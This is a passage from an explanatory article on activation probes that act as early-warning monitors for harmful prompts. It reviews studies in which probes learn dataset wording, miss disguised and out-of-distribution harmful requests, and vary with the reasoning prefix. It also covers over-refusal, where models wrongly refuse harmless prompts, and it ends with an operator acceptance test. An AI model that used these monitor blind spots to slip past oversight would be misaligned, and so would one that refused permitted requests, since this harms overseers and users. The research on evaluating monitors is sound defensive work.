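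Sometimes the prompt alone doesn't determine the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a model a prompt about identity theft and supplied the first sentence of its reasoning. When the sentence began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to", the model refused in all 15 runs. When it began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might", the model complied almost fully every time. They chose this prompt from those whose outcomes depended most on the reasoning, so most prompts are probably more predictable.

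### Learning the data set instead of the harm

Wang and colleagues had trained each of the probes that flagged XSTest's harmless prompts on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. In the standard test, which uses new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the probes on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections the probes had not seen. The table shows some of the results for probes trained with harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca.

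| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar collections | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
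| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Random guessing would catch about half of the harmful prompts, so a probe that catches almost none must be relying on a feature that makes harmful prompts look harmless. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions, because its harmless training prompts were instructions and the prompts in ForbiddenQuestions were questions. Such a probe would classify the harmful prompts in AdvBench as harmless because they are instructions.

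The researchers ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the familiar collections, so wording alone was enough to do well on them. The researchers also had GPT-4o make harmless versions of the harmful prompts by changing as little as possible, such as turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased them without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83 to 100% correctly.

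Choosing a different layer did not solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught only 23 to 46% of AdvBench's prompts. But when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models were at least 96% accurate. These models could therefore tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, even though the probes had not learned to detect the difference.

These experiments were a harsh test because no harmless training prompt resembled a harmful one, so nothing in training required the probes to distinguish a bomb from bread. The results show how badly probes can fail when their training set is narrow, but they don't prove that the activations lack the information.

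In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used a much broader set of 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Fomin trained probes on all but one collection, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on familiar collections and 0.912 on unseen ones. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

The average combines very different results from different collections. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench's prompts but only 43% of HarmBench's. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.4% of one collection of harmless instructions and 17% of a collection of ordinary business emails. An operator who used the instructions to set the threshold would get a false-alarm rate about 40 times as high on the emails.

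Fomin also found that a classifier using only the activations could identify which collection a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Most of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing the collection was often enough to get the label right. But the drop also appeared in collections that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its training collections, and none improved results on unseen collections by more than 0.7 percentage points.

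Reading activations still helped with some attacks. At false positive rates of 3 to 4%, the probe caught 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 29% for the text classifier Llama Guard. But on openly harmful requests, the probe caught 65% and Llama Guard caught 97%. Comparing them on only one kind of request would mislead a developer about which was better.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

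Some harmless requests may produce activations similar to those of harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on 100 malicious and 100 harmless prompts in each of three models. The probes separated these two groups well, but they classified another 100 harmless prompts, of a kind that models often refuse, much like the malicious ones. For the often-refused prompts, the logit lens showed both "sure" and "unfortunately".

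The researchers argue that this overlap is why many defences against harmful requests also make models refuse harmless ones. For example, one defence reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 14% to 5%, but refusals on three sets of harmless prompts rose from 40% to 76%. Those prompts are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so refusals in ordinary use would be much rarer.

The probes may exaggerate the overlap because, like the probes that confused bombs and bread, they were trained without harmless examples that sounded dangerous. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the researchers had removed any that the models tended to refuse.

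Where the probe reads could also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests clustered with other harmless requests at the last token of the user's message, and with refused requests only at the last token of the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues read the last token of the input, so their probes may have detected that the model was about to refuse, not that the request seemed harmful. To test this, a researcher could train probes at both positions and compare how many wrongly refused harmless requests each one flags. If this explanation is right, reading a few tokens earlier would reduce false alarms.

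### Reducing the errors

The most direct response to these problems is to train the probe on matched pairs, where each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar wording. The probe then can't succeed by learning the topic or the wording. Fomin's seven corrections did not include matched pairs, so the effect of this training on unseen collections remains an open question.

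Another option is to ask the model to classify the input, then run the probe before it answers. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it would not affect the answer. The table shows averages over nine collections of harmful prompts, each tested with a probe that was not trained on it.

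| Model | AUROC without the instruction | AUROC with it | Caught at a 1% false positive rate without it | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

The instruction helped, but the probes still missed about half or more of the harmful prompts. On WildJailbreak, the Gemma probe without the instruction had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 8% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

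David and Fomin also tried an instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". For Llama, this raised the AUROC almost as much as the real labels. But at a 1% false positive rate, the meaningless labels reduced the detection rate by 8 percentage points, while the real labels increased it by 20.

Later checks have more text to work with and can catch changes that an early reading misses. The drop that Yin and colleagues found is a reason to check a reasoning model again at the very end of its reasoning, just before the answer starts. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea in training by showing models some harmful text before each refusal, instead of teaching them to refuse immediately. They also gave less weight to malicious examples that resembled harmless ones. For Llama-3-8B, successful attacks fell from 14% to 9%, and refusals of harmless prompts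 fell from 40% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-7B, both rates barely changed.

With error rates like these, an early flag is better used to trigger the second check in a cascade than to block the request. A language model that reads the request and judges it directly is a good candidate for that check, since the models did well when Wang and colleagues asked them to do this.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on an early warning, an operator can require it to pass six checks. The operator should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

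| Check | Procedure | Reason to reject the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | Leave whole topics and whole collections out of training, then test on them with matched pairs | It often ranks the harmless request above its harmful twin |
| Text-only baseline | Train a text classifier on the same examples | The probe adds nothing to the text classifier |
| Fixed false positive rate | Fix the threshold, then test on new harmless and harmful requests | It raises too many false alarms or misses too much harm |
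| Final outcome | Let the model answer each prompt several times | Its scores don't predict harmful answers, if that is its purpose |
| Lead time | Measure how long before the harm each alarm arrives | Too few alarms leave time to act |
| Model updates | Repeat the other five checks after each update | It no longer meets a pass mark |

**Unseen topics.** Holding out whole topics matters because a model may represent harm differently from one topic to another. In a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers say the direction for harmfulness can vary between categories of risk, while the direction for refusal is more consistent. A probe trained on fraud and weapons might therefore miss a break-in. The operator should check the result for the worst topic as well as the average. In Fomin's tests, the detection rate for one collection of attacks on AI agents was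 99% with one model and 0% with another.

A simple word-counting classifier and a capable language model are both useful text-only baselines for a probe. If the word counter matches the probe, the test is probably too easy. If the language model does better than the probe, the probe may still be worth using as a first check because it takes little compute.

**Fixed false positive rate.** The harmless requests should include ordinary traffic and requests that resemble harmful ones, with a separate false positive rate for each. The test also needs enough of them. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the rate after a test with no false alarms:

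$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A probe that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless requests could still have a false positive rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless requests without a false alarm, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A model's final answer to the same prompt can vary, so one answer per prompt isn't enough to test a warning. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each piece of reasoning. An operator can use the same design to compare a probe's score with the share of the 25 answers that are harmful. If the warning is only about the request, a refusal doesn't make it wrong.

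Suppose an operator needs a warning at least 100 tokens before the harmful part of an answer. If a monitor eventually catches 90 of 100 harmful answers but gives that much warning for only 20, its useful detection rate is 20%, not 90%. The operator should measure accuracy at each position where the monitor will read, because a model may encode the same information differently at later positions. If the developer claims that the monitor can detect the kind of harm before the specifics, the comparison should also correct for the fact that broad labels are easier to get right, since a correct specific label implies the correct broad one.

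Updating a model can affect the probe's accuracy, the model's behaviour or both. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged after they retrained models to accept harmful requests. A harmfulness probe could therefore still recognize the requests while the model answered many more of them. The warning needs retesting after an update or a change to how the model runs, such as FlexiDepth's layer skipping.
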